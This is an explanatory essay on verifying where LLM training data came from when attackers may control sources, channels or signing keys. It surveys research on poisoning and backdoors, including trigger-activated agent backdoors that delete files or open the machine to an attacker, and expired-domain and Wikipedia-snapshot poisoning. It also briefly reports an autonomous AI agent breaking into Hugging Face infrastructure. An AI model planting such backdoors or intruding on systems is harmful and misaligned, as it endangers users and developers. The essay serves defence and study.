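# Establishing where training data came from when an attacker may control every source

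## What a provenance claim says and what it rests on

Developers train large language models mostly on material that other people made. Most of it comes from the public web, often through organisations that crawl and filter it and publish the result as a dataset. Developers then use smaller datasets, some written by contractors and some generated by other models, to teach the model to hold a conversation, refuse certain requests or operate a computer. The *provenance* of a piece of data is the record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it on the way. A provenance claim is an assertion that such a record is correct, for example that a report came from a particular laboratory and that nobody has changed it since March.

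Provenance matters in disputes over copyright and privacy, and for security because of *data poisoning*, the planting or altering of training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The *verifier* is the person or program that has to decide whether a provenance claim is true. The verifier can tell little from the data alone, since a forged laboratory report and a genuine one are both just text files. So the verifier relies on a *trust anchor*, which is something accepted without further proof, such as a public key obtained years ago, a device or the verifier's own observation.

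### From a kitchen tap to a training run

In an invented example, a technician at a water company draws a sample from a kitchen tap on 3 March and measures 18 micrograms of lead per litre. The company publishes the result on its website, and two years later a developer trains a model on a dataset that contains the report. Somebody could have falsified the result at any of four stages.

1. **The source.** The company is the source, the party that first produces the data. The technician can write 4 instead of 18, or somebody can tamper with the instrument so that an honest technician writes 4. No later check on the file will catch this, because a correct version of the file never existed.
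2. **The channels.** The report travels through a hosting firm, a network and a crawler's archive, and each of these is a channel. Whoever controls one can substitute another report. Web addresses also lapse, and the next buyer decides what the old link returns. According to the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset this way for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60.
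3. **The curator.** The curator selects, labels and publishes the dataset. A dishonest curator can alter the report or attach a false label to it. An honest one can collect at a bad moment: Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an edit made just beforehand can enter the snapshot before anyone reverts it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by this route.
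4. **The developer.** The developer downloads the dataset, removes duplicates and stores the result until training. An employee or an intruder can swap files here, after every outside check has passed.

An attacker can also falsify the record of the report's origin without changing the report itself, for instance by putting the company's name on a page the company never wrote. A check that stops an attacker who controls one lapsed website may be useless against one who controls every source, every channel and the signing keys.

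### Intact, authentic and false

Data has *integrity* if it has not changed since a stated moment, *authenticity* if it comes from the party named as its source, and *truthfulness* if its content is correct.

Suppose the water company's manager orders the technician to write 4 micrograms when the tap water contains 18, and the company signs the report with its own key. Two years later, the developer checks the signature, and the check succeeds. The file has integrity because it is bit for bit the one the company signed, and authenticity because the company issued it, but the figure is false. Now suppose a journalist retypes the true figure from memory and posts it anonymously. That post would fail checks of both integrity and authenticity, even though its figure is correct.

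To learn whether the report is true, the verifier needs separate evidence about the event, either from testing the tap again or from somebody else who tested it in March. The NSA acknowledges this limit when it recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata on the origin and editing of a media file. It quotes a statement that the metadata "does not allow a consumer to determine whether a piece of content is 'true'".

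A supplier who promises "data integrity" could mean only that the data has not changed since a certain date, or could mean the much broader definition in the US intelligence community's lexicon. That definition, which the NSA quotes, is the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, pedigree, lineage and conformance with business rules.

### The basic tools

A *cryptographic hash* is a function $H$ that turns a file $d$ of any length into a short string of fixed length. If one digit in the lead report changes, the string changes completely, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A verifier who recorded $h = H(d)$ in March can hash today's file and compare the result with $h$. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since $h$ was computed, but not whether it was changed before then. If the verifier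 fetches $h$ from the same server as the file, an attacker who controls the server can replace both.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It computes a signature from the report and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the report and that key. A successful check shows that somebody with the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. It shows that the company signed them only if the company kept its private key secret and the verifier has the company's real public key.

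A *certificate* addresses the doubt about whose public key it is. It is a statement that the key belongs to a particular name, issued and signed by a *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks applicants. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities' keys, so the verifier no longer needs to have met the water company. The verifier does need the authority to be honest and competent, because an attacker who controls an authority can certify their own key in the company's name.

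An *attestation* is a signed statement about data, a process or a machine, for example "we removed every document from these websites". The signature shows who made the statement, but for most attestations the verifier has to trust the signer that it is true. However, some processors can sign a statement about the software they run, which is called *remote attestation*.

*Redundancy* means getting the same information from several sources or channels and comparing the results. If the water company, the city health office and a university each tested the tap, an attacker who wants a wrong figure accepted has to falsify more than one result. This protection disappears if all three sent their samples to the same laboratory. A *common cause* is a single weakness like this, which an attacker can exploit to compromise several sources or channels that seem separate.

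In a *challenge-response* test, the verifier sends an unpredictable request, such as a fresh random number to sign, that only a party with the claimed data, key or device should be able to answer. Because the request is new, an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded answer. A correct answer shows that the other party can use the key or the data now, but not how they obtained it.

### Why a few bad documents matter

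This would be less pressing if poisoning required a noticeable share of the training data. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, and even 0.1% of a modern dataset is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the usual ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

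The poisoned documents were meant to train in a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. An increase of 50 indicates visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

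Verifying the origin of nearly every training document can still leave enough unverified ones for an attack. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents at an assumed average of a thousand tokens each. A developer who managed to verify the origin of 99.99% of them would still have 26,000 unverified documents, about a hundred times as many as the attack needed.

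Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned samples again determined the outcome, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller sets, where they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

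The gibberish output in this study, though, is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage, survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further clean training did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor. No one knows whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough at the scale of today's leading models.

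In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was text that a user's own request might naturally contain, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare trigger string that the attacker had to inject, the figure was 10.5%. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

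But 0.1% of that corpus is half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents are not always enough, and harder behaviours probably need more. Hu and colleagues still conclude that developers should treat the provenance of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, because later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor and a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

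Post-training data gives attackers a second way to attack a model. Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to test them, warned about this in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, where an outsider's commands run on the user's machine. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment from the same month by researchers at Northeastern University and Microsoft. The team fine-tuned two small open models as coding agents on about 2,400 clean task records plus poisoned ones. Once triggered, the agents deleted the user's files, leaked the commands the user typed or opened the machine to the attacker, depending on the version. The most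 successful version worked in 96.2% of trials.

That figure depends on the test conditions. On unfamiliar code repositories, the attack never worked when the poisoned records amounted to 10% or less of the clean ones. It worked in roughly a third to two thirds of trials at 25%, and became reliable only at 50%. Syros and colleagues take this as a sign that coding agents are harder to poison than chat models. Their result does not contradict the near-constant number, because the clean set stayed the same size, so the count of poisoned records rose with their share, from about 240 at 10% to about 600 at 25%.

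Unlike someone who slips documents into a web crawl, this attacker controls the fine-tuning data and the training method, then publishes the finished model for others to download. A developer who builds on such a model inherits the effects of training data they have never seen, and capability tests may not reveal a problem. After some further training, one poisoned model outscored its clean counterpart on one of two coding benchmarks.

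### What official guidance recommends, and against whom

The NSA, which gives the most concrete advice, tells organisations to take data from authoritative sources where they can and to log its path in a signed database that permits additions but no silent changes. It advises curators to publish a hash of every item, and downloaders to discard any item whose hash does not match. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, with certificate authorities vouching for the keys. Organisations should process the data in secure enclaves, which isolate a computation from the rest of the machine.

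Most of this assumes an attacker with little money who is outside the supply chain, such as someone who buys lapsed web addresses or makes a well-timed Wikipedia edit. The NSA mentions insiders at the developer but offers much less against a corrupt curator, and it concedes that its defences against last-minute edits depend on trusted curators who can recognise a malicious change. For raw web crawls, which have no curator and no original version to hash, it suggests trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only when it appears on many different websites. This works as long as the attacker does not control many websites. The NSA also urges buyers to demand certification that a dataset contains no *known* compromised data, but a supplier can honestly certify this and still ship poisoned data that nobody has found.

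The NSA proposes adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when these are few, but results published five months later by Souly and colleagues showed that this did not stop the backdoors they tested. A few hundred poisoned samples still worked in a model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as a smaller model. Training on clean data *after* the poisoned samples may help somewhat.

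*Data Provenance*, a page in the AI security guide of the American research organisation RAND, passes on similar recommendations from industry to use hashes, signatures, certificates and validation through several sources. It also lists signals for scoring how far to trust a document, including citation counts and the author's institution. It doesn't specify an attacker, which is a serious gap. A respected institution's name is good evidence that a document didn't come from a stranger with a new website, but it can't rule out an attacker who has broken into the institution's own site.

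*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers both data poisoning and supply-chain attacks. It does not specify a particular attacker or an acceptable level of risk, so a developer who uses it still has to write down who the attacker is and what that attacker can reach.

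## Listing what the attacker controls and what lies beyond his reach

To decide what the attacker can reach, the verifier has to list every source, channel and trust anchor that the provenance claim depends on. The sources include any instrument that took a reading. The channels include the curator as well as the networks, hosting firms and vendors. The trust anchors include the certificate authorities and the computer that runs the verifier's checks, both of which are easy to forget.

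Beside each entry, the verifier notes who or what could change it, including administrators, software vendors and login services. A name that appears beside several entries is a possible common cause. Dates matter too, because an attacker gains control of a source or channel at a particular time. An attacker who took over a website in June could not have altered the copy that the verifier saved in March. But if the verifier downloaded a public key from that website in July, the key cannot serve as an anchor, since the attacker may have put it there.

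### Four attacker levels

The later sections measure each method against four levels of attacker.

1. **Some sources.** The attacker decides what some of the suppliers write, for instance by bribing an employee or tampering with an instrument. The other sources are honest, and every channel delivers what it received.
2. **Every source.** The verifier receives exactly what the sources sent, and all of it may be false.
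3. **Every source and channel.** The attacker can also alter, delay, withhold or replay anything on its way to the verifier, and can answer questions that the verifier addresses to a supplier. The verifier's keys, earlier records and devices are still sound.
4. **Every source, channel and trust anchor.** The attacker holds the signing keys or the authority that certifies them, has rewritten the earlier records and controls the devices.

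Real attackers seldom fit a level exactly. Someone who buys a lapsed web address controls part of one channel and no source, and someone who breaks into a certificate authority controls an anchor and perhaps nothing else. Each level sets an upper limit on what an attacker controls, so a guarantee that holds at level 3 also holds against the buyer of the web address. A guarantee that fails at level 3 may still be good enough against that buyer, but the verifier has to go back to the inventory to find out.

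### Five suppliers and one login

A hypothetical developer buys one million documents from five suppliers, 200,000 from each. Suppliers A, B and C keep their files on the same hosting site, while D and E each run their own server. All five sign their documents through the same login provider. An employee logs in, the provider confirms the employee's identity, and a signing service issues a short-lived certificate for the employee's key. The developer downloads the files and keeps every document whose signature matches the supplier's name.

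Sigstore, a public service for signing software, works in roughly this way. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, its certificate authority accepts a valid login token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof that the signer owns the identity. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that a valid signature therefore does not guarantee that the signer should have been able to log in, since somebody may have compromised the account or the login provider itself. In the example, whoever controls the login provider can sign as any of the five suppliers.

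A forged signature is useless until the forged document reaches the developer, so the attacker's gains depend on the combination of things they control.

| What the attacker takes over | Documents they can replace if the developer checks signatures | Documents they can replace if the developer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| The hosting site | None | 600,000 |
| The login provider, if suppliers use it only for signing | None | None |
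| The login provider and the hosting site | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| The login provider, the hosting site and the servers of D and E | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The login provider, if suppliers also use it to upload their files | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

To find the smallest set of compromises that lets the attacker forge every supplier's documents, the verifier lists, for each supplier, every combination that is enough to forge that supplier's documents. For A these are {A itself} and {login provider, hosting site}. For D they are {D itself} and {login provider, D's server}. The verifier then picks one combination $K_i$ for each supplier so that the number of distinct items, $|K_A \cup K_B \cup K_C \cup K_D \cup K_E|$, is as small as possible. Corrupting the suppliers one by one takes five compromises. Going through the login provider takes four if the suppliers use it only for signing. If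 they also use the same login to upload their files, which is natural for a small company, compromising the login provider alone is enough, even though the invoice lists five sources.

The count doesn't measure how difficult the attack is, since a large login provider may be harder to break into than five small suppliers put together. It also doesn't show whether one person set up several of the suppliers under false identities. Many attackers don't need to control all five suppliers. The 250 documents that were enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues would be 0.025% of this dataset, and any one supplier could slip them in. Control of all five matters when the developer relies on the suppliers to contradict each other.

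Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, reports in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production infrastructure. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets. If Hugging Face had hosted A, B and C, the developer could have confirmed that finding only with evidence from outside the site, such as hashes recorded before the intrusion or signatures the intruder could not forge.

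A compromised login provider might at least leave traces. Sigstore records the certificates it issues in a public log that permits additions but no deletions. A supplier who watches the log can therefore spot a certificate it didn't request, though the developer may already have trained on the documents by then.

### When everything comes from the attacker

At level 4 the verifier's position is much worse, and a cleverer test cannot improve it. The tap-water report can illustrate why, through a short argument about two possible worlds.

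1. In the honest world, the tap water contains 4 micrograms of lead per litre. All five suppliers have documents that correctly give this figure. They create keys, obtain certificates, sign, and answer any question the verifier asks.
2. In the attacker's world, the water contains 18 micrograms. The attacker cuts the verifier off from the real suppliers and the real login provider, and runs copies of the programs that the honest ones would have run in the honest world. The copies create new keys and certificates and sign documents that give the figure as 4.
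3. Whenever the verifier asks a question, the attacker passes it to the right copy and returns the answer. The copy answers as the honest supplier would have.
4. Let the verifier's *view* be everything the verifier receives from start to finish. Every possible view $v$ then has the same probability in both worlds: $\Pr[v \mid \text{honest}] = \Pr[v \mid \text{attacker}]$.
5. The verdict depends only on the view and on the verifier's own random choices. Therefore $\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{honest}] = \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{attacker}]$. A procedure that accepts honest data 99% of the time accepts the false data 99% of the time.

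A verifier that rejects all data cannot be fooled, but it has no training data. A bigger computer, a statistical test or an AI reviewer does not help, because each only processes what the verifier already sees.

The argument depends on three conditions. Everything the verifier sees must pass through the attacker. The verifier must have no earlier key, secret or observation that would distinguish the two worlds. And the attacker must be able to do whatever the honest sources could do. General knowledge counts as an earlier observation, so the attacker can only tell lies that could be true as far as the verifier knows. The verifier would reject a report of four kilograms of lead per litre, for example.

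Cryptographers reached this conclusion while studying how strangers can communicate securely. *Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) considers parties who want to compute something together over a network in which every message goes through the adversary. The adversary can disconnect the honest parties from each other and hold a separate session with each one, playing all the others, and the honest parties can't tell. In the example, the attacker would isolate the developer and play all five suppliers. An honest majority doesn't help, because the adversary can divide the honest parties into groups as small as he likes.

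Barak and colleagues also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the adversary can be limited to splitting the honest parties into separate groups and impersonating everyone outside each group. In their protocol, each party creates a signing key and sends the matching public key to everyone else. Each party then signs the full list of keys it has received, and stops if any two lists differ. Communication within a group is then as secure as if the channels had been authenticated from the start.

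A party can still get *session authentication*, which means knowing that all the messages in a session come from the same counterpart. It does not get *entity authentication*, which means knowing who that counterpart is. Session authentication is useful to a developer because it can show that whoever signed the first batch of documents also signed the tenth. Whether that signer is the real supplier or an impostor depends on whether the developer made contact with the supplier before the attacker arrived.

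The protocol also leaves each party with a list of keys that identifies its group. Anyone who could see every party's list would notice that the attacker had split the parties into separate groups. So if the developer and supplier D read their lists to each other over a telephone line that the attacker does not control, they will discover the fraud. But then the telephone line is a trust anchor, and the attacker is no longer at level 4.

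### Where secure channels come from

Two papers from the 1990s examine what two parties must already have before cryptography can help them. *Security Architectures Using Formal Methods* (Boyd, 1993) models users who pass keys to one another. An authentication channel from a user assures the recipient that the user wrote the message, and a confidentiality channel to a user lets only that user read it. Boyd proved that if a user has either kind of channel at some moment, she had one or the other at every earlier moment. Users who start with no secret or shared keys can never obtain a secure channel by exchanging messages, so someone has to deliver the initial keys physically, for example by courier.

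Boyd applied this to a flawed scheme in which a central office distributes keys. Two users who want to talk each choose a random key, encrypt it with the office's public key, which everyone knows, and send it to the office. The office then picks a key for their conversation and sends it to each of them, encrypted with the random key it received. But the office cannot tell who sent those random keys, so a user may end up sharing the conversation with an attacker. The flaw can be found from the theorem without examining the messages, because the users began with no secret or shared key.

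A developer could easily make the same mistake by giving the five suppliers an upload page that encrypts each file with the developer's public key. The encryption would prevent others from reading the documents in transit, but it wouldn't show who sent them.

Maurer and Schmid, in *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks*, added the element of time. They presented the work at a conference in 1994, and the journal version is Maurer and Schmid (1996). They write $A \to B$ for an insecure channel and $A \bullet\!\!\to B$ for one on which only $A$ can send, so that $B$ knows who is speaking. A digital signature carries this property from an earlier channel to a later one:

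$$A \bullet\!\!\to B \text{ at time } t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad A \to B \text{ at time } t_2 > t_1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \bullet\!\!\to B \text{ at time } t_2$$

If supplier D hands over its public key in person in March, the developer can recognise D's documents on an insecure network in December. Cryptography has moved the dot from one channel to another. Maurer and Schmid's central assumption is that cryptography cannot create a dot or transfer it between users, so a dot has to come from something else, such as a passport check or a familiar voice. They thought this assumption was probably impossible to prove and stated it as an axiom. Boyd did prove his version, but only within a model where the only way to gain a channel is to pass a key.

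Maurer and Schmid used the axiom to derive the exact condition for an authenticated channel from $A$ to $B$. A chain of earlier channels must lead from $A$ to $B$, each with a dot at the end nearer $A$, and $B$ must trust every intermediary on the chain. One dishonest authority on the chain can destroy its security. Each of the five suppliers has a chain to the developer, and all five chains run through the same login provider and then the signing service.

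Maurer and Schmid recommended that very large networks have several alternative chains. *DiVerify* (2024) applies a similar idea to Sigstore by adding threshold-based identity verification. In the example, this could mean that at least two providers must vouch for a signer. A prototype added little overhead. If the five suppliers adopted such a rule, the smallest set of compromises would grow from one to two, as long as the two providers shared no weakness.

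### Adding one anchor at a time

The anchor can be small. *Universally Composable Signatures, Certification and Authentication* (Canetti, 2003) shows that signatures and a minimal certification authority are enough to authenticate communication. According to a later survey, *Obtaining Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2007), authentication is impossible without any prior arrangement but becomes possible with a bulletin board on which each party can register a public value under its own name. The board need not check that the party knows the matching secret, but the attacker must be unable to post under somebody else's name.

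A short shared secret can also limit the attacker. Barak and colleagues showed that when two parties share only a password, an attacker between them gets exactly two guesses per run of the protocol. If the developer and supplier D have agreed in person on a random six-digit code, the attacker's chance of impersonating one to the other in a given run is at most two in a million.

**An uncompromised public key.** Suppose the attacker controls all the channels and the login provider, but two years ago an employee of D gave the developer D's public key on paper, and D keeps the private key on its own machine. The simulation now fails at step 2, where the attacker invents new keys, because the copy of D has to produce signatures that match the old public key and the attacker doesn't have the private key. The developer can be sure that 200,000 documents came from D, and the attacker can only withhold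 them or resend old ones. The other four suppliers may still be copies, unless D has checked their keys and the developer trusts D to vouch for them.

This protection depends entirely on the attacker not controlling D, even if he controls the channels. If he controls D as well, as at level 3, he can make D sign whatever he wants, and the signature will be genuine. The same happens if somebody steals the private key.

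**An earlier hash.** Suppose instead that the developer hashed the whole dataset in March, before the attacker controlled anything, and kept the result on paper. The attacker's simulation also fails at step 2, because documents written by the copies would not match the hash. Unlike a signature, the hash has no secret to steal, but the attacker still wins if they can replace the paper, and the hash does not protect documents written after March.

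**The verifier's own measurement.** Finally, the developer could send someone with a testing kit to the kitchen tap. This breaks step 3, because the reading comes from the tap instead of from the attacker. The kit shows 18 and the documents give 4, so the two worlds no longer look alike. Of these anchors, only a measurement bears on whether the data is true, so it still works when every supplier is corrupt. But the water may have changed since March, and an attacker who expects the visit may fit a filter.

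Measuring also takes time, so the developer can check only a sample. If 250 of the million documents are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of $k$ documents contains at least one of them is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{250}$$

A random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 22% chance of including a poisoned one. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would have to check about 12,000. Even then, a poisoned document may consist of true statements and a trigger phrase, so checking its facts would not expose it. Many documents, such as diaries and conversations, make claims that the developer has no independent way to check.

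### The cost of faking a world

One natural objection to the impossibility argument is that no real attacker has the budget to simulate every source. To make a false lead figure hold up, the attacker would have to alter the health office's records and the university's, rewrite the newspaper story that quoted them, and have somebody ready to answer the supplier's telephone. All the fabrications would have to agree, and the verifier chooses where to look.

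The objection is strong when the verifier is checking a well-documented public fact, but much weaker for poisoning, because the attacker does not have to fabricate every document. They can fetch the million genuine documents from the real suppliers, change 250, sign all of them with new keys and pass them on. They then only have to make the changed documents consistent with other sources. A document that pairs a trigger phrase with gibberish contains no claim that a newspaper or a university could contradict.

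People who say that nobody could fake the whole internet often mean that something lies outside the attacker's control. If the verifier can find the newspaper story on paper in a library, then the library is a trust anchor and the attacker is not at level 4. That may well be true, but the verifier should list the library in the inventory and ask who could have altered its copy. High cost is a separate protection that applies when the attacker could reach everything but would have to spend too much to do it.

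Cryptographers have worked out one precise form of protection based on the resources an attack requires. *Pseudonymous Broadcast and Secure Computation from Cryptographic Puzzles* (Katz, Miller and Shi, 2014) assumes that each party can solve computational puzzles only at a limited rate. With that assumption and digital signatures, a group of strangers with no prior arrangement can agree on a set of public keys, no matter how many members are corrupt, and an attacker with one party's computing power cannot pass as five parties.

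The verifier accepts the limit on computing power without proof, and a wealthy attacker may exceed it. Protocols of this type also usually assume that honest parties' messages arrive within a known time, which an attacker who controls every channel can prevent. The keys belong to pseudonyms, and Katz and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not establish anyone's true identity. The developer would learn that somebody had done five parties' worth of computation, but not whether supplier D was one of those parties.

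## Fixing the contents of a dataset with hashes and public logs

A developer who has recorded the hash of a dataset can detect any later change to it. However, many large datasets do not contain the data that a developer would want to hash. LAION-400M, which researchers use to train image models, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from the original websites. Curators publish such lists because the images take up a lot of storage and redistributing them raises copyright and privacy problems.

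*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap attacks on public datasets, one on lists of this kind and one on Wikipedia's regular snapshots. The NSA's figures of $60, $1,000 and 6.5% match the paper's measurements.

### Links that return a different picture

In *split-view poisoning*, the curator and the developer visit the same web address at different times and receive different content. For example:

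1. In 2021 a curator finds a picture of an apple on a small website and records its address and caption.
2. The owner stops paying for the website's domain name, and the registration expires.
3. An attacker buys the name and puts another picture at the old address.
4. In 2023 a developer downloads the dataset and receives the attacker's picture, still captioned as an apple.

The attacker can't edit the caption, because it is stored in the curator's list. The attacker doesn't need to know when the developer will download, because everyone who downloads using the list while the attacker owns the domain gets the substitute.

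Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022 and priced the expired ones. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The paper's figures for 2023 are slightly lower, at 0.01% to 0.61%. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost about $60 a year. Older datasets tended to be more exposed, but new ones were vulnerable too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because the curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images and some domains had expired in that time.

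To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it to match pictures with text. They took 1,000 images whose captions mentioned, say, apples, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture, so that the model would learn to call that picture an apple. The 1,000 images were 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack worked for 60% of the targets. A similar attack made a safety filter classify harmless pictures as unsafe in 90% of cases. Both attacks needed suitable captions, which the team chose from domains that cost $1,000 in total, so an attacker with $60 might not find enough of them. The team also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had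 already done this, and found none.

The NSA recommends that the curator publish a hash of each picture and that developers discard any picture that doesn't match its hash. An attacker who later buys a domain that hosts some of the pictures can still remove them, but can't substitute others.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Hashing does not protect against the other attack, *frontrunning poisoning*. Developers usually get Wikipedia's text from snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot software copies it, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live article minutes later. Any hash of the snapshot is then computed from text that includes the attacker's edit.

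The attacker therefore has to predict when the snapshot software will reach a given article. In 2022 a snapshot of English Wikipedia took nearly a day, and several copying jobs each worked through a range of articles in order of ID number, at a steady pace. Let $t_0$ be the start of the new snapshot and $t_i$ the moment when the software copies article $i$, and let a prime mark the same times in the previous snapshot. Then

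$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i' - t_0')$$

If the software reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach that article about nine hours into the next one. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the time the team later reconstructed from the edit history.

Carlini and colleagues combined the predictions with the time volunteers took to revert edits between January 2021 and June 2022. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They assumed one attempt per article and did not account for blocked accounts or limits on the rate of editing, which would probably stop anyone from reaching that share. But an attacker targeting only a few articles could try repeatedly and succeed more often than estimated. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median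 of 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have shorter and more predictable snapshots.

The team proposed two changes to the timing. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit alive all day to be sure of success. The team estimates that this would protect about 90% of articles, given an average review time of 2.5 hours. Wikimedia could instead hold each copied article for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. 50% of reversions happen within five minutes, and about 90% within a day. Both changes depend on someone recognising the edit as malicious, so a subtle edit that reads like an improvement could survive either.

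### Building a dated record

A curator who wants to fix the contents of a dataset can follow five steps.

1. Hash each item at the moment of collection.
2. Combine the hashes into a single one, the *root*, by means of a Merkle tree.
3. Have a timestamping service sign the root together with the current time.
4. Publish the root in an append-only log, like the one that Sigstore keeps for its certificates.
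5. Before training, have the developer rebuild the tree from the files and compare the result with the published root.

The hash in step 1 should cover everything that training will use, including labels and captions. One release of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, came with hashes of the web addresses and captions but not of the pictures. Checking those hashes would not have revealed that an attacker had swapped a picture.

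A *Merkle tree* hashes items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Take four documents from the tap-water example: the company's report $d_1$, the health office's result $d_2$, the university's result $d_3$ and a newspaper story $d_4$. With $h_i = H(d_i)$, and $\|$ for joining two strings end to end, the curator computes

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad r = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

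The root $r$ depends on every character of all four documents and on their order. If somebody changes 18 to 4 in the company's report, $h_1$, $h_{12}$ and $r$ all change.

The curator could have detected the same change by hashing the whole dataset as one file, but the tree also lets somebody with a single document check it against the root without obtaining the others. Suppose an auditor has the university's result $d_3$ and the root $r$. The curator sends an *inclusion proof*, here $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor hashes the document to get $h_3$, joins $h_3$ to $h_4$ and hashes them to get $h_{34}$, then joins $h_{12}$ to $h_{34}$ and hashes again. If the final hash is $r$, the document was in the dataset. To pass off an altered document, the curator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

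The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so its length grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. For the million documents in the five-supplier example, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. In practice, programs put one marker in front of documents and another in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as a document.

The timestamp shows that the root, and therefore the documents, existed by a certain time, but not when anybody wrote them. A forger who invents a laboratory report in June and dates it 3 March will get a valid timestamp for June, which is suspicious only if the verifier expected an earlier one. The forger would need the timestamping service's cooperation or its signing key to backdate the timestamp itself.

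The developer should run the check in step 5 on the same files that the training program will read, immediately before it reads them. Otherwise an insider can swap the files after the check succeeds. Removing duplicates or splitting text into tokens changes the bytes, so the processed dataset needs its own root. Signed records can connect the processed dataset to the original.

### Forty-eight truck labels

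For *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) built a pipeline of this kind around a model that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset contains about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, about 2.7% of them of trucks. Dahme changed the label on 48 truck recordings to "car" and trained the model three times. On average, the poisoned models classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, the same as for the clean model. If a class makes up 2.7% of the data, getting every example of it wrong can lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Testing each class separately would have exposed the attack, as Dahme notes, but many developers look only at overall accuracy.

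In Dahme's defence, the hash at the bottom of the tree for recording $i$ is

$$\ell_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{wav}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{feat}})$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, $y_i$ is the label, and the last two terms are hashes of the sound file and of its features, the processed version the model trains on. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and aborts if the root differs from the signed one, as it would if even one label had changed.

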